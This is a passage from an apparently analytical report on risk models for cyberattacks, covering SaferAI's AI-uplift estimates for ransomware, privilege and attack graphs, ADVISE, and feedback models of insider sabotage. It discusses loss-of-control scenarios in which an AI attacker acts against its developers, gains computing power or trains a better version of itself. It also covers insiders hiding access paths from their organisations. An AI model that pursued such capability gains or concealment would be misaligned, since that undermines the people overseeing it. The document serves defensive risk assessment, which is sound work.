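Resource Development is at 100 per cent because a gang that cannot obtain malware never launches the attack, so this tactic does not lower the total. Murray and colleagues recognise that the quality of preparation varies a great deal, and that good preparation can produce malware that antivirus software misses. They include that quality in the estimates for later tactics. If better malware raised the chance at Execution from 50 to 75 per cent, the total would rise from 6.4 to 9.6 per cent. But someone has to enter the 75 by hand, because nothing in the chain connects the two tactics.

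Lowering the figure for Resource Development to 50 per cent would only halve the total. It would not capture the benefit of preparation, because a stage in a product, like an action under an AND node, cannot raise another stage's chance of success. Leaving out that benefit matters because small improvements compound. If better preparation made each of the nine uncertain tactics a tenth more likely to succeed, the total would rise to about 15 per cent.

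Murray and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Each tactic either succeeds or fails. The models leave out any tactic that raises the attacker's chances but is not strictly required, which would exclude the burglar's robbery from the earlier example. They assign a single probability to a tactic that the gang uses several times, even though a method that has worked once for moving between machines is likely to work again. Murray and colleagues make these simplifications because each extra factor requires more estimates from experts and increases the risk of fitting the model to details that don't matter.

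### How SaferAI estimates the risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method, which has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
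3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks whose scores indicate how much an AI system could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different benchmark scores.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing many random values from the range each expert considers plausible.

For ransomware gangs without AI, the calculation in step 2 is 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × about $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

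The attacker levels come from a scale of "operational capacity" (OC) developed at the research organisation RAND. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC3, the ransomware gang's level, is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. An attacker stays at the same level throughout a scenario.

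The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each tactic, the experts assume that a particular task is the hardest one an AI system can solve. They then estimate the chance that a gang with full access to the system would succeed at the tactic. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss the results and estimate again.

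This takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

To test its reviewers, SaferAI also falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer would catch large errors, but the test involved only one expert and three numbers, and it doesn't show that the original estimates were right.

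In the models, the chance of success at each tactic is P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B), where B is the benchmark score. Because the experts assume that the previous tactic has succeeded, they can account for some of the attacker's earlier gains. For example, the 65 per cent for Lateral Movement assumes that the gang already has administrator rights. This avoids the mistake of assessing every stage from scratch, at least for gains in access. But the gain is part of the expert's estimate and has no variable of its own, so an analyst cannot remove it to see what would happen if the company reset its passwords. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot calculate the chance of success at one tactic given success at another.

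Considering only the previous tactic is also riskier than they suggest. They justify it by saying that every tactic is necessary for the attack, but that is not quite enough, because the chain rule conditions each probability on all the earlier successes. The shortcut gives the right answer if success at one tactic implies success at all the earlier ones, as it would in an attack with a strict order. But they also say that their sequence need not match the order of the attack. If passwords found during Privilege Escalation help with Exfiltration several stages later, an expert who considers only the stage just before Exfiltration may overlook them.

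### Results for nine kinds of attack

SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. "State of the art" means AI as of October 2025, when the best scores SaferAI used were 55 per cent on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench, by OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model. "Saturated" means an AI system that can solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with state-of-the-art AI than without AI. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, because AI helps them research their targets and write convincing emails. The estimated risk fell for espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' answers indicated that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average, so part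 of the decrease may come from the method. The estimated risk rose again with saturated AI.

These are some of the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. The figures are the most likely values, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets where it is especially wide:

| Quantity | State of the art | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Success at Initial Access | 66% | 77% |
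| Success at Execution | 61% | 60% |
| Success at Privilege Escalation | 76% | 82% |
| Success of the whole attack | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Number of gangs | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 | 250 |
| Damage per year | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The table's chance of success for the whole attack cannot be compared with the earlier 6.4 per cent, which came from multiplying single estimates. The most likely value nearly triples between the two levels of AI, but the ranges overlap almost completely.

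The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk for this scenario than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

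### AI as an input

In all of these models, the analyst sets the AI system's capability by choosing a benchmark score, which applies to every tactic. Nothing the gang or its AI system does during the attack can change this score. Entering a higher score for a better AI system is the same as raising c₀ in a fixed-attacker model.

This is probably a reasonable simplification for one attack by a human gang, but less so for a whole year of attacks. According to SaferAI's figures, each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, more than twice the maximum budget of an OC3 operation. The model gives each of the gang's 200 attempts the same chance of success. The gang's members would presumably keep most of the money, but if they spent some on better tools, the last attempt would be more likely to succeed than the first.

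The simplification is hardest to defend when the AI system is the attacker. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they expect their approach to work for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, although there would be no baseline without AI. The benchmark score would then measure the attacker's own ability. If the AI system gained computing power or trained a better version of itself at one stage, the score would be out of date for the next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, similarly criticizes ATT&CK and other established frameworks as designed for human threats with "relatively stable characteristics".

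The methodology paper considers methods in which the attacker's state can change, such as Markov models, but rejects them because they involve many possible states and need figures that analysts can rarely observe. For a one-year horizon with little data, it prefers a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which ones influence which. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a gain cannot lead back to itself unless the analyst adds a separate copy of each variable for each time period.

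Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system is too dangerous to release. They reviewed the safety frameworks of major AI developers and found that many rely on vague terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers, and treat a system as safe until it crosses a fixed threshold. They suggest combining test results, reports of real attacks and expert opinion in a network that gives the probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. An analyst could then ask which AI capability would do most to push the risk over the threshold if it improved unexpectedly.

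Jackson and colleagues criticise fault trees for their static structure and value Bayesian networks because they can be updated. This updating changes what the analyst believes in response to information from outside the attack. For example, when a new test shows that AI systems have become better at writing malware, the analyst enters the result and the network recalculates every probability. A Bayesian network could also represent changes within an attack by including a variable for the tools an attacker has acquired, with arrows to the later stages that they make easier. Jackson and colleagues mention a comparable use in the chemical industry, where Khakzad and others modelled how an accident in one part of a plant can set off accidents in others. The method therefore allows for capability gains, but only if the analyst thinks to include them and can find the probabilities needed.

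Google DeepMind's 2025 framework measures costs instead of probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues began with the Lockheed Martin kill chain and more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. They asked experts to identify "bottlenecks", steps that take at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources, and then measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. This shows where AI would save attackers the most. If writing an exploit accounts for $60,000 of a $100,000 attack, halving that cost saves 30 per cent of the total, whereas eliminating a $5,000 step saves only 5 per cent.

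A cheap step can still matter if doing it well makes an expensive step cheaper. Suppose the $5,000 step is reconnaissance, and an AI system does it so thoroughly that the exploit costs $30,000 instead of $60,000. The saving is again 30 per cent of the total, but reconnaissance is below the 10 per cent line and would not count as a bottleneck. An evaluator who tested the AI system only on writing exploits from scratch would miss this saving.

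### Assuming too strong a link

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of assuming, without evidence, that success at one stage leads to success at the rest. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing the risks of AI agents, treats a scenario in which an attacker has to achieve several objectives as being as likely as the least likely objective. This rule is practical for ratings such as "low" and "high", which an analyst cannot multiply, but it amounts to assuming that an attacker who can manage the hardest stage will always manage the others.

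The difference can be large. Suppose an evaluator had measured the success rates in the ransomware table separately and did not know how the stages were connected. The weakest link is Execution, at 50 per cent, so the rule gives 50 per cent for the whole attack. Multiplying the rates gives 6.4 per cent. If capability stays the same, the attack's success rate could be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent, because the attempts that succeed at Execution might also succeed at every other stage, or each might fail at some other stage.

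The weakest-link rule can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. For the burglar who robs a shop to pay for a drill, it gives a 10 per cent chance of completing both the robbery and the safe-breaking, when the correct answer is 30 per cent. Like multiplying the separate rates, it is wrong here because it uses the burglar's chance of opening the safe without the drill.

A gain in the attacker's capability helps more at some stages than at others. In SaferAI's ransomware example, better malware would help at Execution, where the main obstacles are antivirus software and monitoring tools. It would help less at Collection, which can fail because the company has encrypted its data and the gang does not have the keys. Lateral Movement can fail because the company keeps its backups on a machine that is not connected to the network, and more computing power would not help the gang reach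 them. Success at different stages can also be correlated because of the victim. A company that is slow to fix flaws in its web application is probably careless about passwords too, so a gang that gets in easily may find the later stages easy without having become more capable.

An evaluator can measure how much success at one stage helps the agent at a later one by testing the later stage twice, once from scratch and once with what the agent would have gained from the earlier stage, such as the cloud account and its computing budget. The success rate from the second test is the one to use in the chain. It will be higher than the first if the account helps the agent break in, and the same if the account makes no difference.

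## Models that record what the attacker has gained

In a state-based model, each state lists what the attacker has gained so far. A successful step moves the attacker to a new state, where it may have different options or a better chance of success. An evaluator who has measured how much a cloud account helps an AI agent also needs to record whether the agent has one, and can use the state to do so. Researchers have built such models since the 1990s. Most record what the attacker knows and can access, but few let its skill change.

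A simple version is the requires/provides model, which Templeton and Levitt published in 2000. Each step of an attack requires some capabilities and provides others. An analyst can describe the steps separately and join them wherever one provides what another requires, without listing whole attacks in advance. Templeton and Levitt use "capability" to mean a piece of information or a situation that a step needs, which in the terms used earlier is mostly knowledge or access. Because the attacker either meets a requirement or does not, the model can represent that a burglar needs a drill to open a certain safe, but not that a drill would only improve the odds of opening it.

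### Privilege graphs and effort

Dacier and Deswarte introduced the privilege graph in 1994. Each node is a set of privileges, such as everything one user may do on a computer system. An arrow from X to Y means that someone with X's privileges can obtain Y's. Some arrows represent flaws, such as an easily guessed password, while others represent features that work as intended. For example, a Unix user at the time could let colleagues use an account without a password by listing them in a file called .rhosts. If Alice listed Bob and Bob listed Carol, Carol could reach Alice's account through Bob's, although Alice never agreed to that.

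Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, give each arrow a success rate λ. The chance that an attacker succeeds before spending an amount of effort x is 1 − e^(−λx), the same formula that Kumar and colleagues use for time. The average effort needed is 1/λ. If there is only one path to the target, the average effort for the whole attack is the sum over its steps:

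1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λₖ

Three steps with a rate of 0.1 each therefore need an average effort of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

Ortalo and colleagues want this number to describe the system, regardless of how many attackers it has or how skilled they are. Each arrow has one rate, which does not depend on what the attacker has already done. But they define effort broadly enough to include the attacker's tools and computing power. An attacker who captured a powerful machine halfway through would find some of the remaining steps easier, and the original rates would then be wrong.

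Assuming constant rates can greatly overstate the effort an attack needs. If each completed step doubles the rate of every later step, three steps need an average effort of 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 instead of 30. The difference is greater for an attacker with limited effort to spend. With 15 units, the attacker has about a 19 per cent chance of finishing if the rates stay constant and a 50 per cent chance if they double after each step. The error also grows with the number of steps. Ten steps need an average effort of 100 at constant rates but just under 20 with doubling, because the later steps take almost no effort.

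On a single path, an analyst can allow for this by entering rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, since anyone who reaches the third step has completed the first two. If several paths lead to the same step, attackers may arrive having gained different things. One rate per arrow is then not enough, and the model has to track more than the attacker's current position.

### Attackers with and without memory

Ortalo and colleagues considered how an attacker would choose among several paths. They found the simplest assumption, that the attacker takes the path with the lowest average effort, unsatisfactory because the attacker would have to know the whole graph beforehand. Drawing the whole graph requires all the privileges in it, and an attacker who already had those would not need the graph.

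They therefore compare two other attackers. A "total memory" attacker can try any attack that the privileges it has gained so far allow. A "memoryless" attacker considers only the attacks that start from its newest privileges, so it never returns to earlier options. "Memory" here means memory of untried options, and neither attacker learns from experience.

To calculate the average effort, the analyst adds up the rates of all the attacks available in a state. If they add up to 0.2, the attacker spends an average of 1/0.2 = 5 units of effort there before one succeeds. Each attack's share of the total rate is the chance that it is the one to succeed first. The average effort from state k is then

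Mₖ = Eₖ + Σ Pₖᵢ × Mᵢ

where Eₖ is the average effort spent in state k, Pₖᵢ is the chance of moving next to state i, and Mᵢ is the average effort still needed from there.

This example has two separate routes to the target, each with two steps. All the rates are 0.1 except for the hard step in the last column, which has a rate of 0.01:

| Attacker | First route only | Second route equally easy | Second route ends in a hard step |
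|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 20 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| Memoryless | 20 | 15 | 60 |

A second route always helps the total-memory attacker but may hinder the memoryless attacker, which half the time tries the second route and gets stuck at the hard step. A system with an additional vulnerability therefore looks three times as secure when measured against the memoryless attacker.

The total-memory attacker gets faster only by having more options, since the rate of each attack stays the same. An analyst could also use this model to represent growing ability by making the rates depend on the privileges gained. This would require no new states, because the existing ones already record every privilege gained. If each success doubled the remaining rates, the 12.5 in the table would fall to about 8.1.

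### Thirteen months on a Unix network

Ortalo and colleagues tried these measures on a real network with about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations. From June 1995 to July 1996, their software scanned it every day for 13 common kinds of vulnerability and built 385 privilege graphs. They calculated how much effort an ordinary user would need to gain the powers of the superuser, who can do anything on the system, or to join the group of system administrators. They did not ask anyone to fix the vulnerabilities, because they wanted to see how the measures would change as the network evolved naturally.

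The total-memory measure changed as expected. In October 1995, a user accidentally let everyone edit his .rhosts file, and the effort needed to become superuser fell by 27 per cent. It rose by 29 per cent two days later, when the user corrected the mistake. In March 1996, several direct attacks on the superuser account became possible for everyone, and the effort fell by 98 per cent.

The memoryless measure was less reliable. By this measure, the same .rhosts mistake raised the effort needed to join the administrators' group by 13 per cent, when the effort should have fallen. In August 1995, one user's settings gave nearly 600 others a means of attack, which created 3,445 new paths to the administrators' group. The memoryless measure more than doubled, as if the network had become much safer. The total-memory measure would presumably have fallen, but there were too many paths to calculate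 it, as there were for that group during most of the experiment.

Even so, the measures helped the administrators in a way that a list of vulnerabilities could not, because a graph shows which vulnerabilities lie on an easy route to something important. The number of known vulnerabilities changed constantly, but most of the changes hardly affected the effort needed to reach either target.

Ortalo and colleagues sorted attacks into four levels of difficulty, with rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and called the assignments "rather arbitrary". A sudden fall in the measure is still a useful warning, because it means an easier route has appeared. But an administrator cannot use the numbers to work out how long an attack would take, or whether attackers speed up as they go.

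### Do human attackers speed up?

Experiments at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden provide some early evidence. In *Security intrusion process*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) describe inviting undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recording their actions. From this and similar experiments, they hypothesized that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and mostly due to luck. In the standard attack phase, they are considerably more likely. In the innovative attack phase, they become less likely again, presumably because the attackers have used up the known methods and must invent new ones.

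Data from the standard phase support using constant rates. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson report that breaches in this phase were statistically equivalent and that the times between them seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as they would with a constant λ. If each breach had doubled the rate of the next, the times between breaches would have kept getting shorter.

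But the breach rate rises when the attacker moves from the learning phase to the standard phase, so a single constant rate cannot describe the whole attack. Suppose a student needs 40 hours to achieve a first breach and then averages one every four hours. Someone who watched only the first 30 hours would conclude that the student could not break in, while someone who measured only the standard phase would expect the first breach after about four hours. An evaluation of an AI agent could go wrong in the same two ways, depending on when it started and stopped.

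The experiments do not show whether the students became better attackers during the learning phase or only became familiar with this particular system. Moving them to an unfamiliar system would have helped to distinguish the two. The three phases also remain a hypothesis that Jonsson and Olovsson drew from their own data, and professional attackers might hardly need a learning phase.

### Attack graphs and monotonicity

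A model that records everything an attacker has gained is hard to analyse because the attacker can hold many combinations of capabilities. If there are 30 capabilities that the attacker may or may not have, there are 2³⁰ possible states, or more than a billion. In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed avoiding this problem by assuming that an attacker never loses a capability it has gained, a property called monotonicity.

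*Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, by Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, presents the requires/provides idea as a graph of exploits and conditions. An exploit is an action that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a condition is a fact such as "the attacker has a user account on machine 2". An exploit requires all the conditions that point to it, while any one of several exploits may be enough to bring about a condition.

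If the attacker never loses anything, one gain cannot prevent another, and the graph needs to show each condition only once. The analyst starts with the conditions that are true at the start, finds every exploit they allow, adds the conditions those exploits create, and repeats this until nothing new appears. With 30 conditions, at most 30 rounds can add anything. The size of the graph grows in proportion to the number of vulnerabilities times the number of connected pairs of machines, which is manageable for real networks. Wang and colleagues mention a tool that uses this approach and can model more than 37,000 vulnerabilities.

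The final list of conditions is a form of reachable capability, at least for access. Monotonicity guarantees that there is one longest list and that the attacker can obtain everything on it. Without monotonicity, the attacker may have to choose between conditions. For example, a burglar who cuts the power to silence an alarm may then be unable to use an electric drill to open the safe. An analyst who assumed monotonicity would wrongly conclude that the burglar could have a silent alarm and a working drill at the same time.

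The assumption therefore exaggerates what an attacker can do. If the goal is not on this list, the attacker cannot reach it with the exploits in the graph. The attacker might still fail to reach a goal that is on the list, because a step on the way would make it lose something it needs later. Neither conclusion accounts for exploits that the analyst left out.

### When one exploit makes another easier

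Wang and colleagues go a step further and let the attacker's experience matter. In their example, an attacker wants full control of machine 2 and can attack it directly or through machine 1. They assign a difficulty of 10 to a buffer overflow, in which the attacker sends a program more data than it has room for. Uploading a forged .rhosts file has a difficulty of 2, and using it to log in has a difficulty of 1. There are three routes:

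| Route | Steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Forged file, login, overflow on machine 2 | 2 + 1 + 10 = 13 |
| Through machine 1, by forged file | Forged file, login, forged file, login, overflow on machine 2 | 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 10 = 16 |
| Through machine 1, by overflow | Overflow on machine 1, forged file, login, overflow on machine 2 | 10 + 2 + 1 + 10 = 23 |

The model combines the difficulties of alternative options like electrical resistances in parallel, so options with difficulties a and b have a joint difficulty of 1/(1/a + 1/b). The whole network has a difficulty of about 11.9, which is lower than that of any single route because an attacker with several options is more likely to succeed.

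On the second route, the attacker forges a file twice. Wang and colleagues point out that the second forgery should be easier, because the attacker already has experience and tools from the first. The ordinary arrows in an attack graph cannot show this, since they represent only what a step requires or brings about, so Wang and colleagues add a function that changes the difficulty of one exploit when the attacker completes another. If the second forgery had a difficulty of 1 instead of 2, the difficulty of the second route would fall from 16 to 15. The third route would stay at 23, because it involves only one forgery.

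This function represents a step that raises the attacker's capability, and the gain applies to machines the attacker has not yet touched. It also makes the total difficulty of an attack depend on the order of its steps. For example, an attack may require two steps, A and B. A has a difficulty of 10, or 4 after B, and B has a difficulty of 6, or 5 after A. Starting with A gives 10 + 5 = 15, while starting with B gives 6 + 4 = 10. Wang and colleagues calculate the total for both orders and use the smaller one. This is easy for two steps, but ten steps that all affect one another can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

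Their method overlooks practice, however. If two exploits are alternatives, it ignores any effect of one on the other, because an attacker who has completed one does not need the other. Attack trees leave out the burglar's robbery for the same reason. The omission does no harm in their example, where the exploits are equally hard and practising would take more effort than it saved. But suppose an attacker can reach a goal either with one exploit of difficulty 10, or with an easy exploit of difficulty 1 followed by a hard one of difficulty 20. Their formula gives a joint difficulty of about 6.8. If the attacker learns something from the easy exploit that reduces the 10 to 3, doing the easy one first and then the other takes a total of only 4. The formula's answer is then too high, which breaks their own rule that the measure should never exceed the smallest effort needed.

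### ADVISE and the attacker who plans ahead

In 2011, LeMay, Ford and colleagues proposed a more flexible model in *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*. Its state records the attacker's access, knowledge and achieved goals. Each attack step has a precondition, a cost, a duration and a set of possible outcomes. Each outcome has a probability, a chance of detection and a resulting state, and all of these can depend on the state in which the attacker attempts the step.

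In the earlier burglar example, one variable records whether the burglar has a drill, and the chance of opening the safe depends on it. A failed robbery can lead to a state in which the burglar is under arrest and has no further options. The model then gives the right answers, with or without a penalty for failure.

ADVISE also models how the attacker chooses what to do. The attacker scores each available step by a weighted combination of cost, expected payoff and risk of detection, and picks the most attractive one. Doing nothing is always an option. The attacker can look a fixed number of steps ahead. A burglar who looked only one step ahead would never rob the shop, because the robbery has a cost and a risk but does not achieve the goal. With a second step of foresight, the burglar would see that the robbery improves the odds of opening the safe. An attacker's foresight therefore helps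 determine whether it tries to increase its own capability.

Skill is separate from the state. The attacker profile gives each skill a level from 0 to 1, and LeMay and colleagues provide no way for a step to change that level. However, knowledge can sometimes substitute for skill. In one of their examples, a skilled attacker can enter a company's network by exploiting its VPN, a protected connection for remote staff. An attacker without that skill can still enter through the VPN after stealing a password.

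They tested the method on two designs for an industrial control system. In one, the database of plant readings sits in the ordinary office network. In the other, it sits in a "demilitarized zone" (DMZ), a separate network between the offices and the control equipment. They simulated five attackers for 500 minutes each, with each attacker looking four steps ahead:

| Attacker | Target | Effect of the DMZ |
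|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | Plant data | Takes longer but still succeeds |
| Lone hacker | Plant data | Chooses not to attack |
| Disgruntled employee | Plant data | Lacks the skill to attack |
| Disgruntled system administrator | Plant data | No effect |
| Terrorist organisation | Control server | No effect |

The lone hacker gives up because the extra steps make the attack unattractive, so a more valuable target might change the result. The employee's result depends on the assumption that skill stays fixed. This is reasonable for most people over a period of 500 minutes, but less so for an AI agent that could download a specialised tool or pass the task to a more capable model in that time.

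Descriptions of ADVISE differ on whether an attacker's skills can change. *Implementing the ADVISE Security Modeling Formalism in Möbius*, by Ford, Keefe and colleagues, describes the software version, in which skills have values from 0 to 1,000, and states that these values are constant. But the Möbius documentation, *ADVISE Atomic Formalism*, lists skills among the things that a step can change and describes them as skills that the attacker may have or "sometimes may eventually gain". If skills can change, an analyst could model a burglar who lacks the skill to open a certain safe until he practices on easier locks. The documentation's own lock-picking example is a step that requires skill but does not improve it.

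ADVISE does not require monotonicity either. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an attacker who has access to a web server and knows its main password can shut the server down. This achieves the goal of denying service, but the attacker loses access to that machine. An analyst could model detection in the same way, with an outcome in which the attacker loses a stolen account.

### An attacker who changes its mind

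Other models let the attacker revise its beliefs during the attack. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) simulates attacks on a company network that includes an industrial control system, to compare rules for deciding which software flaws to patch first. The model's state includes the stage of the kill chain, which flaws the defender has patched, and whether the attacker has no, partial or full control of each machine.

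One model has two attackers. The first follows a fixed script of five exploits, based on past campaigns by a hacking group known as APT3, that starts with a web server and ends with a device that controls industrial equipment. The second estimates which flaws the defender has patched, and updates its estimates and plan after every attempt. In the model, an exploit fails against a patched flaw 90 per cent of the time. If it also failed 40 per cent of the time against an unpatched flaw, an attacker who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the flaw was patched would raise that estimate to 69 per cent after one failure and 84 per cent after two. After enough failures, the attacker tries something else.

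This attacker gains knowledge of the network and access to its machines, but not skill. An exploit's chance of success depends on the flaw and the defences, and practice does not raise it. The attacker does better over time because it stops trying attacks that are unlikely to work.

Jiang and colleagues compared five patching rules over 100 simulated attacks each. Four of the rules have fixed priorities. The fifth, their own, changes its priorities in response to what the attacker does and how much of the budget is left. The last column below subtracts the cost of patching from the value protected:

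| Patching rule | Attacks that compromised nothing | Value protected | Patching cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe flaws first | 7% | $168,870 | $3,722 | $165,148 |
| Severity and likelihood of exploitation | 6% | $166,640 | $6,815 | $159,825 |
| Most valuable machines first | 11% | $172,390 | $3,885 | $168,505 |
| Best ratio of risk to cost | 7% | $171,340 | $5,671 | $165,669 |
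| Adaptive rule | 21% | $175,510 | $7,266 | $168,244 |

The adaptive rule stopped the most attacks outright and protected the most value, but it cost nearly twice as much as protecting the most valuable machines first. Protecting the most valuable machines first had a net value $261 higher, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues do not report separate results for the scripted and adaptive attackers, so their study cannot show whether the best patching rule depends on the attacker's ability to adapt. Testing all five rules against each attacker separately would show this. Adding a third attacker, whose exploits became more reliable with each success, would show whether growing skill also affects which rule is best.

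### Too many states, too few measurements

The more a model records about the attacker, the more computation it takes to run. Ford and colleagues measured this with a small ADVISE model that has eight attack steps. Each additional step that the attacker looks ahead multiplies the number of possibilities by four. Simulating 100,000 attacks took about five seconds when the attacker looked three steps ahead, and more than five hours at nine steps.

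Storing the attacker's decisions reduced both times to about half a second. In ADVISE, an attacker in a given state always finds the same step most attractive, so the software needs to work out each decision only once. This works well when attackers keep returning to the same few states. Recording two skills as whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 would multiply the number of possible states by more than a million, while recording each as low, medium or high would multiply it by nine. An attacker would reach only some of these states in practice. A coarse record of skill is therefore feasible in many cases, and probably as precise as the available evidence allows.

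Estimating the model's inputs is harder than running it. An attack with ten steps needs ten success rates if the attacker's capability is fixed. If the attacker might gain any of five things along the way, there are 32 combinations of gains, and each step could have a different success rate for each combination, for a total of 320 rates. An analyst can reduce this number by assuming that each gain multiplies a step's success rate by a fixed factor, whatever else the attacker has. The model then needs ten starting rates and 50 factors, one for each gain at each step. But the assumption fails if two gains are useful only together, such as a drill and a power outlet.

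Measuring the rates would be better than estimating them, but Ortalo and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Real attacks on any one system are too rare to compare with a model's predictions, and hired testers may not behave like real attackers. An accurate measurement would also need many attacks on an unchanged system, but real networks change from day to day. Testers also remember their earlier attacks, so they cannot attack the same system twice as beginners.

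Some of these obstacles are smaller when the attacker is an AI agent. An evaluator can restore the same test network before each attempt and start the agent with no memory of earlier attempts. The evaluator can also start the agent from any chosen state, as in the test with and without the cloud account, and run it enough times to estimate each success rate. The agent might behave differently outside the test, but the rates in the model would at least come from measurements.

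## Models in which gains produce further gains

A burglar who robs a shop to pay for a drill improves his chances once. If he uses the drill to rob more shops and spends the money on better tools, each gain helps produce the next. This is a feedback loop, in which a gain raises the rate of further gains, or a loss raises the rate of further losses. A state-based model such as ADVISE can represent such a loop, but its main purpose is to find out whether the attacker reaches a goal and by what route. Feedback models show whether the attacker's resources tend to grow or shrink, and how quickly.

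### Stocks, flows and loops

System dynamics, which businesses and governments have used for decades, is a method for modelling feedback. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) explains its two basic elements, stocks and flows. Stocks are quantities that accumulate, and flows are the processes that add to them or drain them. The water in a bath is a stock, and the tap and the drain control its flows.

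Suppose a criminal hijacks other people's computers and uses them to find and hijack more. The stock is S, the number of hijacked computers. Each week, the criminal gains g new computers for every one already hijacked, and the owners clean up a fraction l of them. The number a week later is

S(t + 1) = S(t) + g × S(t) − l × S(t)

If g is 10 per cent and l is 8 per cent, 100 computers become about 280 after a year. If the owners clean up 12 per cent a week instead, the 100 computers fall to about 35, even though the criminal is equally skilled. An attacker tends to expand when its average gains per cycle exceed its losses, and to disappear when they are smaller. The point at which the two are equal, here where g equals l, is the growth threshold.

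*The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of loop. A reinforcing loop keeps pushing a quantity in the same direction, as when people with flu infect others, who infect more people. A balancing loop pushes a quantity back towards some level, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A loop is balancing if it contains an odd number of negative influences, in which an increase in one thing reduces another, and reinforcing if it contains an even number or none. Hijacked computers that find more computers to hijack form a reinforcing loop. If a rise in hijackings also prompts owners to clean up faster, that response forms a balancing loop, because it has one negative influence: faster cleanup reduces the number of hijacked computers.

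Delays in detection also matter. If no owner notices anything for the first ten weeks, 100 hijacked computers become about 260 before anyone cleans up the first one. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) describes a diagram of stocks and flows as a graphical form of differential equations. Once an analyst supplies starting values and rates, a computer can simulate how the system develops.

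### How insiders hide their access

Moore and colleagues applied this method to sabotage by insiders. They studied 30 cases in which employees or former employees attacked the computer systems of their own organisations in the United States, typically after a dispute, a demotion or a dismissal. Their model counts "access paths", the routes that an insider could use to reach an important system. One stock contains the paths that the organisation knows about, and another contains the paths that it does not. Four flows change them:

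| Flow | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Adds an unknown path | The insider creates a secret account |
| Forgetting | Makes a known path unknown | The manager who let the insider have a password leaves the company |
| Discovering | Makes an unknown path known | An audit finds the secret account |
| Disabling | Removes a known path | The IT staff change a shared password |

Forgetting helps the insider without any effort from them, so it is a change from outside the attack. The insider's own acquisition of access paths is a change from within the attack that can reinforce itself. A secret account makes the insider's activity harder to notice, which makes it easier to create more of them. In 75 per cent of the cases, the insider created access paths that the organisation did not know about.

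A reinforcing loop like this can level off. Suppose an insider acquires two hidden paths a month, and the organisation finds and disables a fifth of them each month. The number settles at ten, because a fifth of ten is two. If the hidden paths make the insider so hard to notice that the organisation finds only a tenth of them, the number settles at 20. The number grows without limit only if the organisation stops looking, or if concealment keeps improving fast enough to offset the growing number of paths to find.

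The organisation's behaviour creates another loop, which Moore and colleagues call the "trust trap". Managers who trust their staff may monitor them less. They then see fewer warning signs, so the staff seem even more trustworthy, and monitoring declines further. An insider can therefore become more dangerous without gaining any skill or access.

The two loops help explain why dismissing a hostile employee can make things worse. In a fictional case that Moore and colleagues use for training, a company dismisses a system administrator, disables his access and changes its shared passwords. The managers do not know that a colleague gave him a personal password months earlier. He logs in from home that night and plants a program that deletes the company's essential software a week later.

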